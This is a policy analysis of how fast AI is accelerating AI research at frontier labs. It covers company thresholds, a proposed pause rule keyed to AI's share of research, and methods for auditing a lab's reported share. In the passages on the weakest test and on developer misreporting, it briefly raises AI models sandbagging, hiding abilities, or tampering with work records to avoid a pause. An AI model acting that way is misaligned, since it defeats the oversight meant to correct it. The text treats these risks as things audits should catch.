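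Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, doubted that the jump was so large. He used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result, although at least one older score on his chart doesn't match the public figure. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was better evidence for doubt. It scored one point above the old trend, a gap Anthropic considered normal variation. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, which put it about five months ahead. A single larger model could produce a jump like this without any change in the pace of research.

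The summer's models made that explanation less likely. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and, as thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5*, was the first Opus model on the Mythos trend line. Opus models are smaller and cheaper than Mythos, so size alone can't explain its score. METR then added Anthropic's unreleased models and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Without those models, thezvi thinks, one could still have argued that Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace had otherwise not changed.

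METR's range for the true change in pace, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the interval for the index. The index may overstate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's AI progress. Fast progress alone isn't enough, because Anthropic also has to find that AI caused the increase and that it has lasted.

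In April, Anthropic compared the slopes of its index, then interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were secret. It also converted the staff poll into an estimate of overall progress and got a multiplier below 2. It concluded that it was well short of the doubling.

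Anthropic's later findings moved closer to the limit. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, again reported no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. The estimated multiplier was then at least 1.5, thezvi writes, and it was 1.7 in the system card for the later Claude Haiku 5.5.

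METR published its figure of about 2 six weeks after the September finding, and the two conflict less than they seem to. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so the multiplier due to AI is about 1.7, short of 2. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range gives a multiplier between 1.2 and 2.6, so Anthropic could be below a strict twofold test or well past it.

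### The multiplier as a trigger

The multiplier's main advantage is that it measures what people want to limit. It doesn't depend on anyone's task list or on where AL3 ends and AL4 begins, and worthless work doesn't raise it.

Measuring the multiplier does require a comparison with a world without AI, which gets harder to make over time. Interviews could separate human from AI contributions in April because some of the important work had happened with little AI help. By August, Claude was collaborating on about 90% of Anthropic's R&D, so few advances from now on will happen without it. The old trend line can stand in for the world without AI, but it assumes progress would have continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, which nobody can check.

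A speedup also takes months to show up in the multiplier. Suppose a lab's index normally rises 15.5 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. After four to five months, its models would be 5.8 points above the old trend, and in April a gap of that size didn't convince Anthropic that the change would last. Meanwhile, staff would be using the better models to build the next ones. Outsiders may wait even longer, because a lab may not release its strongest model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release its "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos. By contrast, AI's share of Anthropic's merged code had passed 80% in May.

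A lab that opened a large data centre would progress faster even with no change in its AI, so a rule based only on the pace of progress could pause its work just because it had bought more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but it had access to internal data that a regulator might not get.

Counting only the part due to AI creates the opposite problem, because it leaves out the speed-up from growing compute. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which at a weight of 0.45 makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour speed-up reached 3.5, AI's multiplier would only just have reached 2, but research would be going about five times as fast as it would with no AI and today's compute.

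A lab could remove the effect of training compute from the measure by tracking how much compute it needs to reach a fixed test score. If that amount began halving twice as often, software progress would have doubled in speed. Published estimates of the normal rate differ too widely to give outsiders a reliable baseline, though labs could supply one from their own records. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the link between better models and faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the feedback loop, and that labs have much more relevant data than they have released.

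## Writing the trigger: which number, against which baseline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for AI that does AI research. These thresholds depend on the pace of AI progress, how much AI helps researchers, or whether AI could replace whole research teams. None uses an intermediate share of research done by AI, such as 50%.

### Thresholds that companies have already written

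The most detailed threshold is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic finds that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, provided the speedup is plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration.

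The replacement test is a share threshold set at 100%, counting the research AI could do. The doubling test is met when one year brings two years of progress. If a normal year tripled both compute and software efficiency, for ninefold growth overall, a doubled year would bring 81-fold growth.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates accelerating AI research from fully automating it.

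| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Progress without much help from AI | Improve security, log all AI development, test alignment, publish risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Improve security |
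| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI substantially speeds up AI progress | Historical rates | Improve security, review safety before wide use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | The human team | Improve security further, review safety before wide use |

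Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an outright stop, and that stop would come very late. Anthropic would delay its work if it had a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that would soon have one had strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fell short. The first condition would be hard to establish while OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher.

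Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter, committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

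Anthropic has also reworded the doubling test twice this year. In April, it clarified that it meant a doubling of overall AI progress, because the old wording could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In July, it excluded cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows. In the changelog, the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

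On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had judged on 6 November that Anthropic was already past the threshold, without having seen the unredacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, almost four months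 before the declaration.

Under the July policy, the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Later that month it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei wrote that the company did this "proactively", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In this full test of the industry's best-documented threshold, people argued for months about whether Anthropic had crossed it, the company decided the matter itself, and no pause followed automatically.

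### Has anyone proposed a share?

Nobody seems to have published a rule that requires developers to pause when AI does a specific share of AI research and gives reasons for choosing that share. The closest is a passing suggestion by Chan and colleagues that policymakers may have to decide "whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement in AI R&D". Such a minimum would cap AI's share, but they raise it as a question that better data could help answer.

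A declaration from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing states that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. This is also close to a limit on automation levels, since AL4 (AI leads and a person approves) differs from AL5 (AI works alone) mainly in requiring human approval. It would allow AI to lead every task in the lab as long as a person approved each one.

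Researchers disagree about fixed limits. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the interviewees were split on whether regulators should set "red lines". Almost all favoured measures to make the research more transparent. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample probably leans towards those who already cared about the question. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal or government use, so a trigger that covered only released models would probably miss them.

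### Choosing the share, the level and the list

A drafter who wants to use a share must first decide what it counts. The best candidate is the share of tasks done by AI, weighted by the hours each task took before AI, because it doesn't change when AI gets faster or cheaper or when tasks are split into smaller ones.

The baseline needs a date for "before AI", and the latest usable year is probably 2024. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code, so hours recorded in 2025 would already reflect some help from AI. Labs founded since 2024 have no earlier records and would have to use weights from older labs.

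The baseline matters just as much for a rule about speed. METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi, so it included months in which AI was already writing code. If AI had made progress 10% faster on average during that period, METR's figure of 1.9 would rise to about 2.1 when measured against a period with no AI, which would put a company over a twofold limit instead of under it. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by requiring a comparison with progress that lacked significant AI contributions. But it also sets the limit at twice the fastest extended progress on record, over at least three model generations, which makes it harder to reach.

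The next choice is the automation level. If the share alone triggers a pause, AL4 is the better cut-off, because at AL3 a person still makes the decisions. A 50% limit at AL3 would have stopped Anthropic by August. If the share only triggers closer outside scrutiny, AL3 is better, because an early inspection does little harm and a lab can't avoid it by supervising its AI a little more closely.

A fixed task list goes out of date, as it did with compilers, but a lab that updates its own list can lower AI's measured share. The threshold could therefore use the old list, with AI's share of new work reported separately. When the list has to change, the lab could report AI's share on both versions for two or three months, and the higher figure would count toward the threshold. Statistical offices similarly overlap the old and new baskets of goods when they update a price index. If the example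 lab dropped coding from its list, the 70% on the old list would still count.

### One lab or all of them, one reading or several

Suppose AI does 70%, 40% and 25% of the research tasks at three labs of equal size. The industry average is 45%, so a 50% limit on the average would let the leading lab continue, but the same limit on each lab would make it stop while the others caught up. Anthropic argues that a lab can pause alone immediately, but that this mostly changes who is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

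This suggests inspecting each lab, and pausing every lab near the frontier once any of them meets the conditions. A lab could then lose months because of a rival's number, which seems unfair, but it would have a strong reason to want its rivals' numbers checked.

A single reading can be wrong, so OpenAI's Critical level requires an acceleration that lasts several months. But AI's share can rise quickly during the wait. Anthropic's share at AL4 rose by about 25 points in six months, and at that rate it would rise 12 or 13 points in three months. If the example lab's share rose that much from 70%, its labour speed-up would go from 2.7 to nearly 4 before the rule took effect. One reading is enough to start an inspection, but two consecutive readings seem a reasonable requirement for a pause.

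### Setting the value

The drafter first has to decide which quantity should not double. Rearranging Amdahl's law then converts a chosen labour speed-up S into the share of tasks done by AI, (1 − 1/S) ÷ (1 − 1/k), where k is how many times faster AI is than people.

| What doubles | Labour speed-up (S) | AI 3 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
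| Research work done by the staff | 2 | 75% | 56% | 51% |
| Software progress, with labour and compute counting equally | 4 | impossible | 83% | 76% |
| All AI progress, if software and compute growth each supply half | 9 | impossible | 99% | 90% |

In the second row, the progress multiplier is 2. Reaching that takes four times the research labour because compute hasn't grown, and AI that is only three times faster than people can't supply that much labour even if it does all the research.

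The last row follows Anthropic's example of a doubled year. If compute still grows threefold, software has to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of software progress in one, which takes nine times the labour if labour counts for half. So "double" in a law could mean that AI does anywhere from about half to nearly all of the research.

OpenAI's High level fits the top row. If the engineer assisting each researcher got as much done as the researcher, the labour speed-up would be 2. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast. If all of that came from labour, again counting for half, it would take 25 times the labour, which means an AI share of 97% with AI a hundred times faster than people.

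These values also assume that people spend no time checking the AI and that extra work of one kind can't replace another. With eight hours of review for every 100 hours of original work, the 56% in the table rises to 64% and the 83% to 92%. The values fall if one kind of work can partly replace another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and ten AI workers per researcher, the labour speed-up reaches 2 at a share of 30% and 4 at 53%. A drafter who wants to keep the progress multiplier below 2 could therefore defend any limit from 53% to 92%.

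Judging by Anthropic's numbers, the high end seems too high, at least for a share at AL4. In August, AI led 26% of the company's AI R&D. If the kinds of work had to come in fixed proportions, staff would have been only 1.35 times as productive even if AI had done that part instantly. METR found that progress had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. Much of the gain must have come from work on which AI only collaborated, or from extra AI work replacing human work.

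### How a rule with only a share fails

Suppose the law requires a pause when AI does 80% of a lab's research at AL4 or above, roughly the middle of the second row for fast AI.

The rule could needlessly stop the example lab, because handing analysis to an AI no faster than the staff would raise AI's share from 70% to 85% without speeding up the research.

The trigger could also miss the event it was meant to prevent. The lab's AI might learn to choose directions, the last bottleneck task, in the same month as it learned to analyse results and review work. The share would then go from 70% to 100% between two reports. If AI were ten times faster than people, the labour speed-up would rise from 2.7 to 10 and the progress multiplier from 1.6 to 3.2.

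The lab could also stay under the limit by redefining its work. Closer supervision of the coding could move it from AL4 to AL3 and take 50 points off the share. A lab at 85% could instead add 40 hours of human checks on AI agents to the list, which would lower the share to 85 hours out of 140, or 61%. Those checks are real work and arguably belong on the list, so an inspector would find it hard to call this cheating.

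### A combined rule

In a note under its policy's threshold, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties. The company once had a separate threshold, in place from March 2025, for the ability to automate entry-level AI research, but by February 2026 it found this ability increasingly hard to rule out without subjective judgements. Chan and colleagues also recommend using metrics together, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

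Under the rule below, AI's share of AI research triggers an inspection, and other evidence determines whether to pause. The rule's numbers are starting points for debate.

1. Every developer near the frontier reports monthly what share of its AI R&D is at AL3 or above, weighted by hours from 2024. The report covers unreleased models.
2. When the share reaches 50% in any report, outside evaluators get access to the developer's internal data. They keep it even if the share later falls.
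3. Each quarter the evaluators estimate the progress multiplier due to AI. Each month they test whether AI can do the remaining human tasks as well as the developer's own staff, at up to five times the cost.
4. If the plausible range for the multiplier includes 2, the developer has to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. If the central estimate is 2 or more in two consecutive readings, or if AI passes the test on every remaining task, all developers near the frontier stop training more capable models.
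6. The pause ends when the evaluators accept the developers' case that their safeguards are adequate for the models they have.

The five-times cost limit comes from Anthropic's replacement test, and the 60 days come from the low end of Amodei's proposed waiting period. The last clause has no number because a paused lab makes too little progress to measure. A falling share would not justify resuming, since the AI would be just as capable as before.

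The table shows how the rule would apply to the example lab as its AI took over one task after another, always working ten times faster than people.

| AI does | Share | Labour speed-up | Progress multiplier, with labour counting for half | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | Inspection starts |
| Coding and experiments (today) | 70% | 2.7 | 1.6 | Inspection continues |
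| Analysis as well | 85% | 4.3 | 2.1 | Pause after two readings |
| Everything | 100% | 10 | 3.2 | Pause at once |

The third row is the least certain. If labour's weight is 0.19, as Anthropic's April statements imply, the multiplier at a share of 85% is only 1.3. Evaluators unsure which weight was right would have a range of multipliers that included 2, so the lab would face the 60-day wait but could otherwise carry on.

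The rule handles the earlier failures better. When the AI takes over analysis without working any faster, the share rises but the multiplier stays at 1.6, so the lab continues. Moving coding from AL4 to AL3 changes nothing, because the share already counts AL3. The programmers of 1958 would have resumed work after an inspection. The monthly test also gives some warning of a jump from 70% to 100%, provided the evaluators can test a new model before staff start using it.

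That test is the weakest part. Coding is easy to grade, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so evaluators would have to rely on past decisions with known outcomes. Anthropic has run a small test like this, and the results depended heavily on how good the human choice was. A capable model might also hide its abilities. Anthropic warns in its policy that at this stage AI may do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and that evaluators should treat key evidence as possibly manipulated.

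The rule would have started an inspection of Anthropic by August at the latest. METR's findings imply a multiplier of about 1.7, with a range that includes 2. On those figures, Anthropic would have faced a 60-day wait in November instead of the 14 days it chose, but no pause. If the rule had counted expected progress, as Anthropic's policy does, the declaration of 10 November would have stopped every frontier lab. Counting expected progress makes a trigger take effect earlier, but outsiders can't check a company's expectations, and a company that knew its forecast could halt the industry would probably forecast less progress.

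### Whether to use a number at all

The best argument against fixed numbers is Anthropic's experience with them. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or be far too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. Two years later it still considered its doubling test hard to apply. Uncertainty over the right share also weighs against a fixed number, since the same aim can justify limits nearly 40 percentage points apart.

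Setting a numerical trigger also changes how people behave. Companies may race up to the limit or shape their records around it, and regulators may relax when AI's share is just below it. Chan and colleagues worry that fast progress could push governments into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable, and a badly chosen percentage could easily lead to one.

The alternative is to rely on judgement, which may have been late in Anthropic's case. METR and Cotra each thought the company might be past its threshold before it declared that it was. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company acknowledged in an earlier version of its prospectus, shortly before the declaration, that it did not always notice significant acceleration immediately and might again fail to notice it in time. The people making the judgement also had a listing to complete and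 competitors to keep up with. A monthly share would at least have made the company consider the question earlier, using figures it had already collected.

If the share only triggers an inspection, it can be quite wrong without doing much harm. If 50% is too low, a few evaluators spend time at a lab that didn't need them. An error in the multiplier of 2 matters much more, because a pause could cost the labs billions and might help developers outside the agreement. The number 2 is also a convention, since progress at 1.8 times the normal pace isn't safe and nothing in particular happens at 2. Anthropic probably liked it because it is easy to explain, and a government might choose 1.5 if it thought safety research needed more time. Whatever the value, the drafters should fix it before any lab is near it, because after that any proposed change will obviously benefit someone.

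## Checking a developer's reported share

A rule that starts an inspection when AI does half of a lab's research only works if someone knows the real share. Outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's 26% figure, because the messages and documents behind it stay inside the company and its own model rated them. They could still check such a figure with access to a few hundred randomly chosen pieces of work and some records the company keeps for other purposes.

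### Why a developer might misreport

A developer can gain by reporting a share that is too high or too low. A high share suggests to investors that the company's AI can do expensive research work and that the next model will arrive sooner. Toner and colleagues note that companies have some incentive to release information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might instead understate automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic has had both motives this autumn, when it filed to go public while its chief executive was asking for laws to slow the industry down.

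For now, developers are mostly tempted to exaggerate AI's share of their research, since no law requires them to pause at any particular share. A binding limit would tempt them to understate it instead, and reported shares might fall in the month the law took effect even if nobody worked differently. Auditors should therefore check the figures at least once before a limit applies, to establish a reliable baseline.

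The records can also be misleading even if the company doesn't intend it. AI agents probably write many of the code descriptions, progress notes and summaries that a rating relies on, so a model that rates the work may be reading another copy's account of it. If these accounts make routine help sound like leadership, the share will come out too high. A misaligned model might also deliberately make the share look low to avoid a pause, and Anthropic already warns in its policy that key evidence may be manipulated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. This review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent.

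### Re-rating a random sample

The auditors and the developer agree on what to count before the reporting period begins. The auditors keep a copy of the task list, the hours each task took in 2024, and written rules for telling AL3 (AI collaborates) from AL4 (AI leads). The agreement also defines what counts as one item, for example all the work that one team did on one task in one month. Otherwise, the developer could split a project that people led into dozens of small requests that AI led.

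At the end of the month, the developer lists every item and its level. The auditors choose which items to check only after that, so that nobody can take extra care over the ones in the sample. They choose at random, but an item that would have taken 40 hours before AI is four times as likely to be chosen as one that would have taken ten. Each chosen item then counts equally, and the fraction of them at AL4 is an estimate of AI's share, measured in pre-AI hours.

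If a fraction *p* of *n* chosen items is at AL4, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 400 items and a share of 26%, the margin is 4.3 points, so the true share is probably between 22% and 30%. The table shows the margin for other sample sizes and the time needed if two people rated each item for 15 minutes.

| Items checked | Margin at a share of 26% | Margin at a share of 50% | Raters' time |
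| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±8.6 points | ±9.8 points | 50 hours |
| 400 | ±4.3 points | ±4.9 points | 200 hours |
| 2,400 | ±1.8 points | ±2.0 points | 1,200 hours |

A team of six could check 400 items in less than a week. Checking 2,400 would take them five weeks, which is too long for a monthly report. The margins also assume the items are unrelated. If the auditors saved time by choosing 40 projects and rating ten items from each, the margin on 400 items could nearly double, because items from the same project would often be at the same level.

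The raters work from the underlying records, such as staff's requests to the AI, their corrections and their approvals. They don't see the developer's rating or how close the developer is to a limit. The team should also re-rate some items from an earlier month to show whether its standards have drifted. If two outside raters disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the developer, the problem is probably the scale, and the audit can't show that the developer got it wrong.

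Small rating errors can change the reported share a lot because so much of the work is at AL3. Suppose a lab has 20% of its work at AL4, 70% at AL3 and 10% below that. If its model rates one AL3 item in ten a level too high, the lab reports 27% at AL4. In a sample of 400 items, blind raters would find about 80 at AL4, or 20%, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. The reported 27% is well outside that range, so the audit would catch the error. With 100 items the margin would be 7.8 points, and the auditors couldn't rule out 27%.

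The lab could make this error without favouring either direction. If its model also rated one in ten AL4 items too low, 28 of the 400 items would be rated a level too high and only eight a level too low, so the lab would report 25%. The error rate is the same in both directions, but the reported share is too high because there are more AL3 items than AL4 items. An auditor who only counted the mistakes might suspect exaggeration.

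Anthropic reported 26% at AL4 and just over 90% at AL3 or above. If its model had rated one in ten true AL3 items as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the real AL4 share would have been about 19%. Nobody outside the company knows how often the model makes this mistake.

A sample can also correct the developer's figure. In the first example, the lab reports 27% based on its own model's ratings of all the work, and the auditors find that 7% of the sampled items are at AL4 only because of a rating error. Subtracting those 7 points gives 20%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.9 from the sample alone. The margin is smaller because the model's ratings cover all the work and the sample only has to measure how often they are wrong. A lab can therefore keep using its own model for most of the rating, as long as it submits the ratings before the auditors choose the sample.

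### Records that are hard to fake together

Blind raters can't correct for false or missing records, so the audit needs to compare the reported share with records that other departments keep for their own purposes.

| Record | What it can reveal | An innocent reason for a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used by internal agents | AI doing much more or less work than the lab reported | New models need less compute for the same work |
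| Code history | A change in who submits code, and when | Staff submit AI's code under their own names |
| Payroll | Staff time that the work records leave out | People think and talk away from their screens |
| Permission lists and approval logs | Work that AI does without real review | Reviewers approve quickly because the AI is reliable |

Compute is probably the most useful of these. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to track it meticulously, because they have to plan training runs months ahead and reserve hardware. Sorting it by purpose is harder, and they suggest using one classifier for the jobs that run on the company's chips and another for its agents' logs. Anthropic has already sorted a week of its R&D compute to estimate how much goes to safety, so at least one lab can do something similar.

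The example lab shows how the check might work. Its 100 researchers work about 200,000 hours a year and do 2.7 times as much research as before. AI has taken over 70% of that research, so it replaces about 380,000 hours of human work for $20 million, or $53 an hour. If the lab claimed a 70% share but had spent only $2 million on agents, the cost would be about $5 an hour, and the lab would have to explain why it was so low. If the lab instead moved coding from AL4 to AL3 and its AL4 share fell from 70% to 20% in a month, but its bill for running agents didn't change, AI was probably still doing the same work.

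Most developers track code changes with Git, software that gives each saved version a fingerprint calculated partly from the version before. If the auditors kept the latest fingerprint each month, nobody could secretly rewrite the earlier history. This wouldn't prevent false labels when code is first submitted, for example if a researcher doesn't say that AI wrote it.

Payroll shows how much human work the records miss. If the example lab's records missed half of the analysis, planning and review, they would cover only 22 of every 37 hours that the lab paid for. An auditor who saw 15 hours missing would know to ask the researchers how they had spent them.

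A permission list shows what AI may do without asking. But Chan and colleagues point out that staff may grant exceptions easily or approve actions without checking them, so auditors should compare the list with the approval logs. If one person approved 400 of an agent's changes in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, the work would be closer to AL5 (autonomous) than to AL4, even if the list required a person to approve every change.

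Someone hiding automation would have to alter all of these records consistently, including bills that the finance department needs to be accurate. That would take several people, and any one of them could report it. An AI might have a better chance of succeeding, depending on which systems it could write to, so the auditors should keep daily copies where the lab's agents can't reach them.

Auditors could also test whether a lab would notice an AI tampering with its work records. Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which a company tells an AI to sabotage research in a realistic copy of the company's systems, then measures how often its safeguards catch the sabotage. They rate the feasibility of such experiments as low to moderate. The same method would work for an audit. The AI could alter 100 work records, and the auditors could count how many the lab found. The results would show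 whether the lab could catch an AI that changed its records, but not whether any AI had tried.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing misses risks that arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The automation share describes how a company works, so no test of a finished model can measure it.

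Anthropic was the first of the two biggest labs to give outsiders access under the September pledges. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space, and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

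The publishing terms are also fairly strong. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval. The top tier, so far only METR, also gets employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

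This access would probably be enough to audit the automation share, although METR's announced task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices. The main gap is model architecture. If a tenth of the sampled items involved architecture and the auditors couldn't see them, the possible range for the share would be ten percentage points wider, because anywhere from none to all of those items might be at AL4. Anthropic could avoid this by letting the auditors see how staff and AI divided the work without showing them the content of the work.

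In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its programme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He is probably right about the lab as a whole. Checking the lab's reported share is a much smaller job, but the same six people would have to do it alongside their other work.

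METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic came from a separate project that began before the employee-like access, according to ETV Bharat. It is still the best test so far of what an outside audit can achieve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined data on training compute, staffing and model performance, read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. An audit of the automation share would need much of the same material. Anthropic had invited METR to look into its August claim that its models had not reached the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The access was enough for METR to disagree publicly, finding it plausible that the models had reached the threshold.

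The publishing terms for that project were much weaker, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to say when the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. Readers have little basis for choosing between these figures without the redacted evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

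OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

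None of these projects examines how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI, and the assessors' limited access would make that hard to check. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic built its index partly from Slack messages, so an auditor working under OpenAI's terms couldn't repeat that method at OpenAI. Apollo Research's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved.

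OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

METR now works inside both companies, so one team could audit both with the same task list and the same reading of AL4, which would make the two shares comparable. But a trigger that covered the whole industry would then depend heavily on one small non-profit, and on companies that could withdraw its access.

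### Laws and confidential reporting

The White House accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, does little to help check a developer's reported share. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could check that a lab's safety controls worked without learning how much of the research AI did. The accord is also voluntary, so a lab could refuse to provide the figure.

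Existing laws don't require developers to report the figure either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which a company can do without publishing any numbers. Toner and colleagues found that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI do little to reveal how automated AI research has become. The 2025 versions of two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with outside assessors of AI but didn't require developers to report AI's share of their research.

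The EU's AI Act comes closer because it lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission could probably ask about automation if it considered this relevant to a model's risks. But Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, the kind most likely to be doing the research.

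Both research groups that have studied the problem suggest keeping some of the data confidential. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for companies to report privately, and they name four promising measures: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how a company divides its compute, and the capital share of its R&D spending. Toner and colleagues suggest detailed reports to the government and general ones to the public. Neither proposal makes the task share a priority for private reporting, but companies could report it through the same channels.

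Companies object that such data would help their competitors, and Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's report. The objection is strong against publishing how a lab divides its compute, which Chan and colleagues consider highly sensitive. It is much weaker for the task share, because auditors could examine the records on the company's premises and send the government only the share, its margin of error and the error rates they found.

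Publishing only an industry-wide figure could still let a lab estimate its rivals' shares. Suppose a regulator published only the average share of three labs of equal size, 45%. A leading lab at 70% could work out from its own figure that the other two averaged 32.5%, and so learn that it was well ahead. The regulator would also need each lab's separate figure for any trigger that applied to labs individually.

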